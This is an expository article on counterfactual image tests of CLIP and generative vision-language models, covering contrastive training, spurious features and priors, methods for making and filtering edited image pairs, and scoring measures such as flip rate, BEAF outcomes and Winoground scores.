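# Counterfactual image tests of CLIP and vision-language models

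## The models under test and the idea of an edited image pair

A counterfactual image test examines which parts of a picture a computer vision model uses to reach an answer. The tester changes one thing in a picture, such as the colour of an object or the background behind it, and gives both versions to the model. If the model answers "polar bear" for a bear on snow and "brown bear" for the same bear on a lawn, the background must have caused the difference.

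Most recent counterfactual image tests examine vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text together. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on pictures and captions from the web. Older image classifiers learned from photographs that people had sorted by hand into fixed classes, and their answers often depended on backgrounds and textures. CLIP did much better than these classifiers on several collections of unfamiliar photographs. Training on web data may have ended the dependence on incidental cues, or it may have shifted the dependence to other cues that the usual tests did not cover. Researchers can check this fairly directly with edited image pairs.

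### Three kinds of model

The older classifiers learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard training set has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. An ImageNet classifier gives each photograph one score per class, and training raises the score of the labelled class and lowers the others. The label is only a class number. It doesn't mark which part of a polar bear photograph is the bear and which is the ice, so the network can learn to use any pattern of pixels that helps to identify the class.

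CLIP is a contrastive model, meaning that it scores how well an image and a text match. (SigLIP is another.) It has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a list of numbers, an embedding, in a space that the two share. The score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, that is, the cosine of the angle between them. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, in batches. A batch of N images and their N captions allows N² pairings, and only N of them are right. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ for a scale factor. The loss that training drives down is

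$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\tau s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{\tau s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first term is small when each image matches its own caption better than it matches the other captions in the batch. The second is small when each caption matches its own image better than it matches the other images, so together the two terms make the loss symmetric. Training adjusts $\tau$ along with the model's other parameters, up to a cap of 100.

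No class labels enter into this, so CLIP needs another route to classification. The user writes each class name into a short text, such as "a photo of a polar bear", and CLIP picks the text with the highest similarity to the image. This is zero-shot classification: the model has had no training on the task itself. To get probabilities, one applies a softmax to the scaled similarities:

$$P(k \mid \text{image}) = \frac{e^{\tau s_k}}{\sum_m e^{\tau s_m}}$$

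In an invented example, the scale is 100, the candidates are "polar bear" and "brown bear", and a photograph of a polar bear on snow has similarities of 0.31 and 0.29 to them. The scaled scores are 31 and 29, so "polar bear" gets a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. If someone replaces the snow with a lawn and the similarities become 0.29 and 0.30, "polar bear" falls to 1/(1 + e), or 27%. The gap between the similarities shifted by only 0.03, but at a scale of 100 that divides the odds by about twenty. A large change in probability can therefore come from a small change in the embedding. The percentage also depends on which rival classes the user put on the list.

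The same pattern appears in real photographs. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs. One CLIP model recognised 97.62% of the polar bears on snow and 70.91% of those on grass.

A generative VLM takes an image and a question and writes an answer. The common design has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a set of vectors, typically one for each small patch. A connector, often a small network, converts those vectors into the form a language model uses for input words. The language model then processes the converted image and the question together and writes the answer word by word. In many of these systems, the vision encoder is taken from a contrastive model. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) compared CLIP with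 six versions of LLaVA, an open generative VLM. Each version joined a frozen CLIP or SigLIP encoder to one of three language models.

A generative VLM may answer wrongly because its encoder lost the relevant detail, or because the language model received the detail but answered from what usually goes with the words in the question. Generative VLMs lack the shared embedding of CLIP-style models, as Mohammad and Younis (2026) point out in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, so testers cannot score them by image-text similarity. Testers instead compare the written answers, or the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no".

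### Spurious features, shortcuts and priors

A spurious feature is an image cue that goes with a label in the training data but does not make the label true. For example, snow often appears in photos of polar bears, but a polar bear on grass is still a polar bear. Spurious features need not be backgrounds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) lists several for an early CLIP model, including a baby for the class "baby pacifier", with an accuracy gap of 62.1%, and a hand for the class "eraser", with a gap of 18.5%. Both cues have an obvious connection to their class, but neither is part of its definition. A model learns such cues because they are useful evidence most of the time.

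A model that relies on a spurious feature is using a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Shortcut reliance is the degree to which a model's answer depends on spurious features. Most models combine cues, so the bear's outline and the snow both add to the score for "polar bear", and shortcut reliance here is how much the snow adds.

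A prior can produce the same wrong answer as a spurious feature, but it comes from what training has made a model likely to answer before it processes the image. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples that camels have humps and basketballs are orange. If a VLM receives a picture of a blue basketball and answers "orange", the word "basketball" in the question could have been enough to cause the error, even with nothing orange in the picture. Because a prior is in the trained model, a tester can't erase it from the pixels as they could a spurious feature. They can only give the model a picture that contradicts the prior and check which of the two the answer matches.

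What counts as spurious depends on the question, and someone has to decide it. If the question is "Where was this taken?", the snow is evidence and the bear is incidental. Geirhos and colleagues say the intended rule in their toy example is "in the eye of the beholder", though people usually agree on it.

### Why change one thing

A toy example from Geirhos and colleagues shows that average accuracy does not reveal which feature a network uses. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it could have been using shape, size (the moons had fewer white pixels) or position, and testing it on more such pictures would not have distinguished the three. When they moved the shapes around,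 accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had learned position.

Photographs have the same problem on a larger scale. If 95 of every 100 cows in a test set stand on grass and nothing else does, a grass detector finds 95% of the cows. A high score or a modest improvement therefore doesn't show whether a model detects the cows themselves or only the grass.

A counterfactual pair avoids this problem. It consists of two images, each with its correct text or answer, that are meant to differ in only one chosen respect. *CF-VLM* (2025) describes the second member as a new image-text pair made from the first by a precise, targeted intervention. Some edits leave the correct answer unchanged. A cow moved to a beach is still a cow, so a model that changes its answer is using the background. Other edits change the correct answer, as when a basketball is turned blue and the question is about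 its colour, and a model that repeats its old answer fails. Because everything else stays the same, the lighting, the wording of the question and how hard the animal is to recognise largely cancel out.

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) notes that image-editing software can make unintended changes, so it accepts an edit only if the image changes enough inside the intended region and very little outside it. If adding the new lawn also blurs the bear's ears, either change could have caused the model's answer to change.

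The original picture has a job as well. It shows whether the model could answer the question in the first place. In the tests of Sun and colleagues, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, answered 78.3% of questions correctly on the ordinary pictures and 46.7% on their counterfactual partners. Without the first number, nobody could say how much of the second was due to the conflict with a prior and how much to hard questions. (The test is severe on purpose: the prompts state the usual fact about the object before asking what the picture shows.)

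Results from Mohammad and Younis suggest that edited images can help in choosing between models. They ranked 18 open VLMs twice, first by error on questions about random objects and then by how often each model reported absent objects that the scene suggests, such as a remote control in a living room. The two rankings were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.15, where 1 would be perfect agreement), so the ordinary error rate would not have helped a buyer find the models that make fewer scene-driven mistakes. Reliance on scene context, which they measured on 100 edited images, predicted the second ranking much better, with a correlation of 0.78 on unedited photographs. The result covers only questions about whether an object is present, and 18 models is a small sample.

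### What web captions could change

There are decent reasons to expect training on web images and captions to weaken shortcuts. The simplest is that the web shows cows on beaches, in barns and in cartoons, and the more settings cows appear in, the less useful grass is for recognizing one. A second reason is that a zero-shot model has never trained on the benchmark it is tested on, so it cannot have learned the quirks of that benchmark's photographs. Radford and colleagues make this argument but caution that a zero-shot model can still exploit any spurious correlation that its web data and the benchmark share.

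Captions may also help directly. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, analysed a simplified CLIP with linear encoders and found two mechanisms. The first works within a class. If most cow photographs show a cow on plain green grass, a classifier trained on labels can easily use the grass to separate cows from other classes. The contrastive loss must also match each cow photograph to its own caption rather than another cow's, so the model has to use details that differ between cows, such as shape and colour. The second mechanism works across classes. If every photograph labelled "tree" has green leaves, a classifier will treat the leaves as part of the tree. A caption that mentions a bare tree behind a wolf lets the contrastive model learn that trees can lack leaves. Both mechanisms need detailed captions,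 and the gain disappears if the captions are only class labels.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, had reached a different conclusion by experiment. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained on the same images twice, once with the text and once with the class labels. Training with the text brought no extra robustness. They argue that captions matter only because they remove the need for hand-labelling, which makes a much more varied supply of images available. The two findings may be compatible, because Flickr titles and tags are not the detailed captions that the theory requires, and the experiment leaves open whether such captions would improve robustness.

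The same Flickr data also shows how captions might create shortcuts. One photograph, which ImageNet labels "drake", has the title "Reflected Duck" and tags that include "lake", "water" and "bird". Detecting the water helps a model learn to match this picture to this text, because the text names it. Other captions only imply the scene. For example, nearly every picture captioned "polar bear" contains snow, even if the caption doesn't mention it. When a user later enters the prompt "a photo of a duck", water in the image may still raise the score, although the prompt doesn't mention water.

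In the simplified model of Xue and colleagues one can see this happen. The similarity of an image and a text comes out approximately as

$$\text{similarity} \approx \sum_i \sum_j C_{ij}\, u_i\, v_j$$

where $u_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the image, $v_j$ the strength of feature $j$ in the text, and $C_{ij}$ records how far the two went together in training. If grass in images went with "cow" in captions, then grass adds to the match with "cow", whether or not there is a cow. How badly this ends depends on how strong the background is. Put some invented numbers in: let the object have strength 1 and a weight of 2, and let the background have strength $b$ and go almost perfectly with the object in training, which gives it a weight of about $b$. A cow in front of the rival class's background then scores about $2 - b^2$. With $b = 1$ the score is positive and the model still picks "cow".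 With $b = 2$ it is −2 and the background wins.

Xue and colleagues assumed a background about as strong as the object and showed an advantage for contrastive training. Wang and colleagues used nearly the same model but assumed a background that takes up more of the image, and proved that CLIP then makes large errors when the usual pairing of object and background breaks. The theorems do not contradict each other because their assumptions differ, but neither can show which assumption fits real photographs.

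Observations of real CLIP models are also mixed. In *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), the models predicted "locomotive" and "bullet train" for pictures with railway tracks even when the object in them was unrelated, probably because tracks and trains so often appear together in the training data. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust than linear classifiers to spurious correlations, but significantly worse when a class name was ambiguous or the image contained writing. More data does not necessarily remove spurious cues. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that even very large datasets contain systematic biases.

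Training on web-scale images and text may have reduced models' reliance on shortcuts or shifted it to other cues. If it reduced reliance, the models' answers should change less than an ImageNet classifier's when any spurious feature changes, including features common on the web. If it shifted reliance, their answers should change less for the cues that misled ImageNet classifiers and more for others, such as writing in the picture or a scene that captions often name. Both could be true for different cues or different models, so distinguishing these possibilities requires editing more than one kind of cue.

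## How the edited images are made and checked

Replacing the background of an animal picture leaves the animal's pixels unchanged, but the lighting on the animal may not match the new background. Redrawing the whole scene fixes the lighting but may alter the animal. Either side effect could change a model's answer.

### Five ways to make the second image

To replace a background, the tester needs a photograph, an outline of the object (a mask) and a picture of the new setting. Software then pastes the object onto the setting without changing the object's pixels. A cow pasted onto a beach may cast no shadow, or may have a hard edge that cows in ordinary photographs lack, and a model can use that edge as a cue. *LGCount* (2026), which makes training pictures for object counters, describes this problem in composites of two kinds of object, where the visible seam helps to predict the answer but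 has nothing to do with the objects. To avoid this, it generates one scene, replaces only the objects in a second version, and joins parts of the two so that the lighting and background match across the join.

With inpainting, the tester masks the object and a generative model fills the hole to match its surroundings. Tests that remove an object from a photograph, such as BEAF, need this kind of edit. Everything outside the mask can stay unchanged, but a removed dog's shadow may then remain, and the model may fill the hole with something new. Artefacts can also appear along the edge of the mask. In *Benchmarking Segmentation Models with Mask-Preserved Attribute Editing*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2024) considered generating a new object while restoring the original background at every step, but rejected this because it left many artefacts along the object's boundary.

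A text-guided diffusion model makes an image from a caption by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. Attention weights control how strongly each word of the caption affects each patch of the image. The model can generate both images of a pair from two captions that differ in one word, or edit an existing photograph to fit a changed caption. The weights locate an object only roughly, so edits can affect areas outside it. Yin and colleagues found that changing an object's colour could alter details of the background next to it, and they report that earlier diffusion-based tests, including LANCE, also changed unrelated regions. Their method therefore uses a mask that adds −∞ to the attention scores between a word such as "violet" and the patches outside the object. The softmax turns these scores into zero weights, so the word has no direct effect on those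 patches. They still had to discard images with noticeable errors by hand.

In 2025 and 2026, testers often gave a general image model a picture and a plain instruction. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, prompted Gemini to change an animal from one colour to another and to preserve the background, lighting and camera angle. Without a mask, the model can also change what it was told to preserve, so people have to review the results. For the VLMBias benchmark, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash add a leg to each animal, ran every edit four times and picked out the good pictures by hand.

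A 3D engine removes the need to edit images. *PUG* (2023) imported 3D objects and backgrounds into Unreal Engine, a program for building video games, and compiled them into scenes that a user controls with a short Python script and a settings file. Since the tester specifies the scene, two renderings can differ only in one setting, such as the background, and its effects, such as reflected light. But rendered animals don't look quite like photographed ones, and the tester can only use objects for which someone has built a 3D model. Flat designs are even simpler to make, and Vo and colleagues altered their flags and chessboards by changing the drawing code.

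### COCO-Counterfactuals, from caption to score

In *COCO-Counterfactuals*, Le, Lal and Howard (2023) fully automated the two-caption method. They began with 25,014 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions, and changed one noun in each. Their software blanked out each noun in turn, and RoBERTa, a language model that fills gaps in text, supplied the ten most likely replacements. The software kept a new caption if the replacement was also a noun and a sentence-comparison model scored the caption's similarity to the original between 0.8 and 0.91. From those, it chose the most predictable caption according to GPT-2, an older language model. For example, it changed "remote" to "toy" in a caption about a child lounging with a remote in his hand.

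These steps favour ordinary scenes, because one language model proposes likely words and another picks the most natural sentence. The changed noun can be an object or a setting ("kitchen" became "field" in one pair), and no step targets cues known to mislead models. The set therefore tests whether a model detects a small change. It is a weaker test of shortcut reliance than a set that deliberately places objects in unusual settings, such as cows on beaches.

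The image generator Stable Diffusion can produce very different pictures from two nearly identical captions. If the captions differ only in the object a child is holding, generating the images separately may also change the child's face, his clothes and the room. To limit such changes, Le and colleagues used Prompt-to-Prompt, in which the two generations share attention weights for a fraction $p$ of the steps. A high $p$ keeps the pictures alike but can stop the new object from appearing, while a low $p$ lets the whole scene change. Since no single value suits every edit, they generated 100 image pairs for each caption pair, with $p$ drawn at random between 0.1 and 0.9.

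Generating 100 candidate image pairs for each of 24,508 caption pairs gave 2.45 million candidates, which were then filtered using CLIP. To pass, a pair needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 between each image and its own caption, and at least 0.7 between the two images. A further CLIP score was used to pick the best remaining pair for each caption pair. For 29% of the caption pairs, none of the 100 candidates passed, which left 17,410 image pairs, or 34,820 images.

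Professional annotators matched every image to one of the two captions, "both" or "neither". They picked the intended caption for 73.2% of the images, the other caption for 13.3%, "neither" for 10.5% and "both" for 3.1%. They picked the intended caption more often for images made from the original captions (79.1%) than for those made from the altered ones (67.3%), possibly because the shared attention weights kept some details of the new caption out of the picture. A counterfactual test needs both images in a pair to be right. Given these two rates, between 46% and 67% of the pairs meet that requirement.

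Le and colleagues sorted 100 of the errors by cause. A subject or object was missing in 27, and a finer detail in 23. Another 15 were annotators' mistakes. In 15 more, one noun included the other, so both captions fitted the picture, as when "kids" became "girls". Some of the failures don't matter for the test. In the kitchen-and-field pair, for example, both pictures lack the tray that the caption mentions, but the setting changes correctly. Changes to people went wrong most often. Of 4,117 images whose altered noun was a word such as "man", "girl" or "people", annotators marked 1,864 (about 45%) as errors. The errors did little harm when Le and colleagues trained CLIP on the images, but in a test, a model can be marked wrong for correctly describing a faulty image.

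Le and colleagues scored the models on retrieval, in which a model ranks all the captions in the set for a given image, or all the images for a given caption. They tested CLIP and two other VLMs of the time, BridgeTower and Flava. The figures in brackets are the relative change from the same model's score on the original MS-COCO photographs.

| Model | Right caption ranked first, all images | Right caption ranked first, images that annotators matched correctly | Right image in the top five, all images |
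|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeTower | 21.7% (−51%) | 26.4% (−41%) | 38.9% (−35%) |
| Flava | 21.3% (−57%) | 26.1% (−47%) | 66.2% (−12%) |
| CLIP | 37.7% (−21%) | 43.3% (−9%) | 62.3% (+7%) |

The small edits account for only part of the drop. The models also had to search 34,820 captions, compared with 17,410 in the MS-COCO comparison, and the images were generated instead of photographed. Scores in the middle column are higher partly because bad images were removed and partly because there were fewer captions to search.

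Le and colleagues also compared scores within pairs, so that the number of captions to search would not affect the results. They took a model's score for the altered image with its own caption and subtracted its score for the original image with that same caption. A negative difference means the model scored the wrong image higher. CLIP, BridgeTower and ViLT (another early VLM) all had much smaller margins on these pairs than on randomly chosen photographs, and each got a significant number of pairs wrong.

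### Filtering with the model under test

CLIP appears both as a filter and as a test subject in this study, and the formula for the final selection shows why that is a problem. Write $t_1$ and $t_2$ for CLIP's embeddings of the original and altered captions, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ for its embeddings of the images made from them. Le and colleagues kept the pair with the highest directional similarity:

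$$D = \frac{(t_2-t_1)\cdot(x_2-x_1)}{\lVert t_2-t_1\rVert\,\lVert x_2-x_1\rVert}$$

This is high when the image embedding moves in the same direction as the text embedding. If the embeddings have length 1, so that the dot product of a caption and an image is their cosine similarity, the top of the fraction multiplies out to

$$[t_2\cdot x_2-t_2\cdot x_1] + [t_1\cdot x_1-t_1\cdot x_2]$$

The first bracket is the margin from the within-pair test, or how much better CLIP matches the altered caption to the altered image than to the original one. The second is the same margin for the original caption. Among 100 candidates for the same two captions, the selection therefore favours the pair for which CLIP most clearly matches each caption to its own image, relative to how far apart it places the two images. If Stable Diffusion draws a good toy but CLIP still matches the picture to "remote", the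 selection will probably discard that picture, although a test of CLIP should find this kind of failure.

Le and colleagues recognised this, called CLIP unsuitable for the retrieval test, and gave its scores only in an appendix, for completeness. CLIP's text retrieval fell much less than the other two models' did, which could mean that CLIP is better. But its image retrieval was higher than on real photographs, which is hard to explain without the filter. The filter doesn't guarantee that CLIP passes, since the best of 100 attempts can still be poor, and a large margin on one caption can outweigh a negative margin on the other. But it makes the set unfit for comparing CLIP with an ImageNet classifier, because CLIP, unlike the classifier, was used in choosing the pictures.

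A filter that compares pixels inside and outside the edited region doesn't have this bias, but it can only show that something changed in the right place, not whether the new object looks like a toy.

### Human review and control edits

Wang and colleagues' review was stricter than a choice between two captions. Two annotators, who weren't told the intended answer, separately answered the same multiple-choice question that the models would later get. An image was kept only if both gave the intended answer and both judged the picture good enough, with no visible editing boundary, for instance, and no leg that was hard to make out. Withholding the answer matters because a person who expects a fifth leg may accept a smudge as one.

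People can still miss traces that affect a model. Only the edited image has been through an image generator, so a model could do worse on it merely because generated pictures have slightly different textures. The usual control is to run the original photograph through the same generator without changing anything relevant. Yin and colleagues did this for segmentation models, which assign every pixel in an image to a class. The eleven models they tested had an average overlap with the correct regions of 86.2% on reconstructed but otherwise unaltered images, and 66.6% on images with the objects turned to wood. Both sets of images came from the same pipeline, so the pipeline alone can't account for the roughly 20-point drop.

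Wang and colleagues also generated or regenerated their ordinary pictures with Gemini. The match isn't perfect, because a pink tiger went through Gemini twice, first to create it and then to recolour it, while the orange tiger went through only once. Making an irrelevant edit to the orange tiger's picture, such as changing a cloud, would make the processing more similar. In COCO-Counterfactuals, Stable Diffusion generates both images in a pair, so comparisons within a pair control for the effects of image generation, but comparisons with MS-COCO photographs do not.

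### When the image generator has the same prior

An Audi badge has four rings, and so do probably nearly all the Audi badges in an image generator's training data. A generator that is asked for five rings may therefore draw four, for the same reason that a VLM may answer "four" when shown five. Suppose a tester asks for 100 five-ring badges and the generator draws four rings on 30 of them. A VLM that counts perfectly will answer "four" for those 30, and a tester who hasn't checked the images will wrongly record 30 errors that look exactly like reliance on a prior.

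Human review removes these pictures, but it also changes which edits are left in the test. Wang and colleagues published their acceptance rates, which differ greatly by type of edit:

| Edit | Candidates | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of a traffic sign | 133 | 90.2% |
| Colour of an animal | 135 | 88.9% |
| Direction an object faces | 158 | 50.6% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 208 | 38.5% |
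| Number of an animal's legs | 302 | 36.4% |

They consider the pattern consistent with generators favouring familiar attributes and layouts, but note that the rejections also include ambiguous and poor-quality pictures. The accepted leg edits are probably the ones that were easiest for Gemini to make. If the generator and the tested VLM have their strongest priors about the same animals, the pictures the VLM is most likely to get wrong are missing, and the test understates the effect of the prior. The acceptance rates alone don't show how large this understatement is.

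Better generators may not solve the problem. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) found that the models it tested, including GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana Pro, did substantially worse on prompts that explicitly ask for something contrary to fact than on prompts for ordinary scenes. Models that were better at ordinary scenes did not always do proportionally better on the counterfactual ones. These models generated pictures from text alone, though, and an image editor that starts from a photograph has less to generate.

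Using a generator and a VLM from different companies is only a partial safeguard. Vo and colleagues looked for an effect of shared origin and found none. On animals edited by Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both gave the usual number of legs every time. Because both rates were at the maximum, a difference between the models would have been hard to detect. The two companies' models were also trained on much of the same web data, so their priors about dogs are likely to be similar. Drawing code has no such prior, so a tester who uses it to add a star to a flag can be sure the star is there.

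## How answers to an image pair become a measure of reliance

Once the edited images have passed review, the tester has two answers per pair and needs a single figure for the whole set. Testers usually start with the accuracy drop, which is simple to compute but easy to misread. It is the accuracy on the ordinary images minus the accuracy on the changed ones.

### Accuracy drops and answer flips

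*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports CLIP's accuracy on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, a drop of 18.2 points. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water, a drop of 8.6 points. Averaging the two classes equally for each background would give 89.4% on water and 84.6% on land. This would hide most of the effect, because a land background lowers accuracy for waterbirds and raises it for landbirds.

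Averaging over classes can conceal effects in the same way. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) ranked the ImageNet photographs in each class by how strongly they showed the class's spurious features, then compared the accuracy of 89 models on the top and bottom photographs. All the models did worse overall when the features were weak. In some classes, though, the models did worse when the features were strong, because the same feature was even more strongly associated with another class. These classes pull the average accuracy gap towards zero, even though the models rely on spurious features there too.

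The size of a drop also depends on where it starts. If two accuracies average 90%, they can differ by at most 20 points (100% and 80%), but if they average 65%, they can differ by 70. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, therefore divided the gap by the largest gap possible. They added noise to either the object or the background and computed

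$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

where $a_{bg}$ is accuracy with a noisy background, $a_{fg}$ is accuracy with a noisy object, and $\bar a$ is the mean of the two. RFS stands for relative foreground sensitivity. A gap of 10 points gives an RFS of 0.5 when the mean is 90%, but only 0.14 when it is 65%.

An accuracy drop is a net figure. If 100 cows move to a beach and a model loses ten correct answers but gains ten others, its accuracy doesn't change, although the background decided 20 answers. The flip rate catches this by comparing the answers $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_i'$ within each pair:

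$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i \neq \hat y_i']$$

The bold 1 equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. A low rate is better for edits that don't change the correct answer, and a high rate is better for edits that do.

Some answers flip for reasons unrelated to the edited feature. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) builds a benchmark from slightly perturbed images that a model answers differently from the originals. So if an irrelevant edit flips 10% of answers, a 12% flip rate after a background change is weak evidence that the model relies on the background.

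A low flip rate can also hide reliance, because an answer flips only when another candidate's score overtakes the leader's. In the softmax used for zero-shot classification, the log-odds between two classes equal the difference between their scaled scores. Suppose removing the snow from two photographs lowers the log-odds of "polar bear" over "brown bear" by 3 in each. In the first, they fall from 5 to 2 and the answer stays the same, while in the second they fall from 2 to −1 and the answer flips. The snow contributed equally to both, so the change in log-odds is the more sensitive measure when a model gives scores or probabilities.

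Questions that a model gets wrong anyway add noise. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) reports flip rates only for questions that the model answers correctly on both the original image and a genuinely transformed one, a restriction adopted after the main runs. This reduces the noise, but each model is then scored on its own, easier set of questions, so two models' flip rates may be based on different images.

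*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures for edits that change the correct answer. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model answers correctly for both images. Among pairs with at least one right answer, the collapse rate is the share in which the model gives the same answer for both images. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a much higher pair accuracy than Kimi K2.6 (77.1% against 41.6%), but also a higher collapse rate (10.1% against 2.9%). Kimi usually changed its answer when the picture changed, but often to a wrong one. Empty answers don't count as collapses either, so a model that often fails to finish can have a misleadingly low collapse rate.

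### Before and after a removal

Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *BEAF*, designed their measures for pairs in which an object disappears. The question, such as "Is there an apple in this image?", stays the same, and the right answer changes from "yes" to "no". Two yes/no answers allow four outcomes:

| Answer before removal | Answer after removal | Name of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True understanding (TU) |
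| No | Yes | Ignorance (IG) |
| Yes | Yes | Stubbornness, positive (SB<sub>p</sub>) |
| No | No | Stubbornness, negative (SB<sub>n</sub>) |

Each measure is the percentage of removal pairs with that outcome, for example

$$TU = 100\cdot\frac{\text{pairs answered "yes" then "no"}}{\text{all removal pairs}}$$

The four percentages add up to 100, so total stubbornness is $SB = 100 - TU - IG$.

A test with 100 removal pairs has 200 questions. A model that always answers "yes" is right on all 100 original images and wrong on all 100 edited ones. Its accuracy is 50%, but its true understanding is 0% and its positive stubbornness is 100%. A model that answers each question "yes" or "no" at random, with equal odds, also has an expected accuracy of 50%, but its expected true understanding is 25%.

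Now take a model with 80% accuracy, or 40 wrong answers out of 200. If the errors fall in 40 different pairs, the other 60 pairs are entirely right and true understanding is 60%. If the errors come in twos, they spoil only 20 pairs and true understanding is 80%. In general, a pair with true understanding supplies two correct answers and a stubborn pair supplies one, so with accuracy $A$ in percent,

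$$2A = 2\,TU + SB \quad\Rightarrow\quad TU = 2A - 100 + IG$$

At a fixed accuracy, a model can get one more pair right on both images only if it also gets one more pair wrong on both. The model that gets 80% of pairs fully right answers 20 pairs exactly backwards, while the one at 60% answers none that way. Judging which model is better therefore requires looking at the other outcomes too.

When a model gives the same answer to both images, the possible explanations also depend on whether that answer is "yes" or "no". A model that answers "no" twice may have missed a small apple in the original. Answering "yes" twice is expected if the model infers the apple from the fruit bowl, though a shadow left in the edited image could have the same effect.

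A fifth measure, indecision, covers questions about objects that the edit left alone:

$$ID = 100\cdot\frac{\text{questions with one right and one wrong answer}}{\text{all questions about unremoved objects}}$$

Moon and colleagues suggest that such changes mean the model is answering at random. They can also come from context. If removing a table makes a model stop reporting a chair that is still there, the table was helping to produce the "chair" answer. A model that always says "yes" has a perfect indecision score of zero, so the score means little without the true understanding score. To make models easier to compare, BEAF also combines the two scores as $F1 = 2/(TU^{-1}+(100-ID)^{-1})$, a harmonic mean that falls to zero as true understanding does.

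### Two images and two captions

Contrastive models produce similarity scores instead of answers, so a pair of images with a pair of captions gives four numbers. As before, $s_{ij}$ is the score of image $i$ with caption $j$, and the correct matches are $s_{11}$ and $s_{22}$. Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, a test in which the two captions use the same words in a different order, defined three scores. An item passes when these conditions hold:

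- **Text score** (the right caption for each image): $s_{11}>s_{12}$ and $s_{22}>s_{21}$.
- **Image score** (the right image for each caption): $s_{11}>s_{21}$ and $s_{22}>s_{12}$.
- **Group score**: all four of these inequalities hold.

Papers don't name these scores consistently. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) swaps the names of the text and image scores, so it helps to check the definitions before comparing numbers.

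With random scores, a model passes the text score 1 time in 4, because it must get two independent comparisons right, each with a chance of 1/2. The same is true of the image score. The chance of passing both, which is the group score, is 1 in 6 rather than 1 in 16 because the two scores reuse the same four numbers. Together, their inequalities require both correct matches to outscore both wrong ones. Four different numbers have 24 possible orders, and 4 of these meet the requirement, since the correct matches can fill the top two places in 2 ways and the wrong ones can fill the bottom two in 2 ways.

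A model that ignores the images can't pass, because it would give each caption the same score with both images. It would then prefer the same caption for both, which is wrong for one of them. *BiVLC* (2024) adopts the scores partly because they discourage such blind solutions.

The group score can fail an item even though the model responds correctly to the change in the image. Suppose that image 1 scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.31 with the other, while image 2 scores 0.33 with its own and 0.24 with the other. Caption 2 gets the higher score for both images, perhaps because it is the more ordinary sentence, so the item fails the text score and with it the group score. Yet each caption matches its own image better than the other image. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, propose a looser condition that this item passes:

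$$s_{11}+s_{22} > s_{12}+s_{21}$$

SigLIP-B16's Winoground score rose from 10.25% to 67% under the looser condition, but the score expected by chance also rose, from 16.7% to 50%. The looser condition assumes that each caption belongs to exactly one image, which a user with a single picture can't assume. It is also particularly exposed to the filtering problem in COCO-Counterfactuals, because the difference between its two sides is the numerator of the ratio used to select those image pairs.

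For generative VLMs, *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025) replaces the inequalities with forced choices, showing either one image with two captions or two images with one caption. It notes that the results are not perfectly comparable with the original scores. The chance level for the group score also drops from 1 in 6 to 1 in 16, assuming the model guesses independently on all four questions.

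### Counting the expected wrong answer

None of these scores records which wrong answer a model gave. When an edit contradicts a prior, as with a five-legged dog, the tester knows in advance what a prior-driven answer would be. Vo and colleagues define the bias rate as the share of answers that match it:

$$\text{bias rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = p_i]$$

Here $p_i$ is the expected wrong answer for item $i$, such as "four". A model that answers "seven" is also wrong, but that error is not evidence that it relied on the prior.

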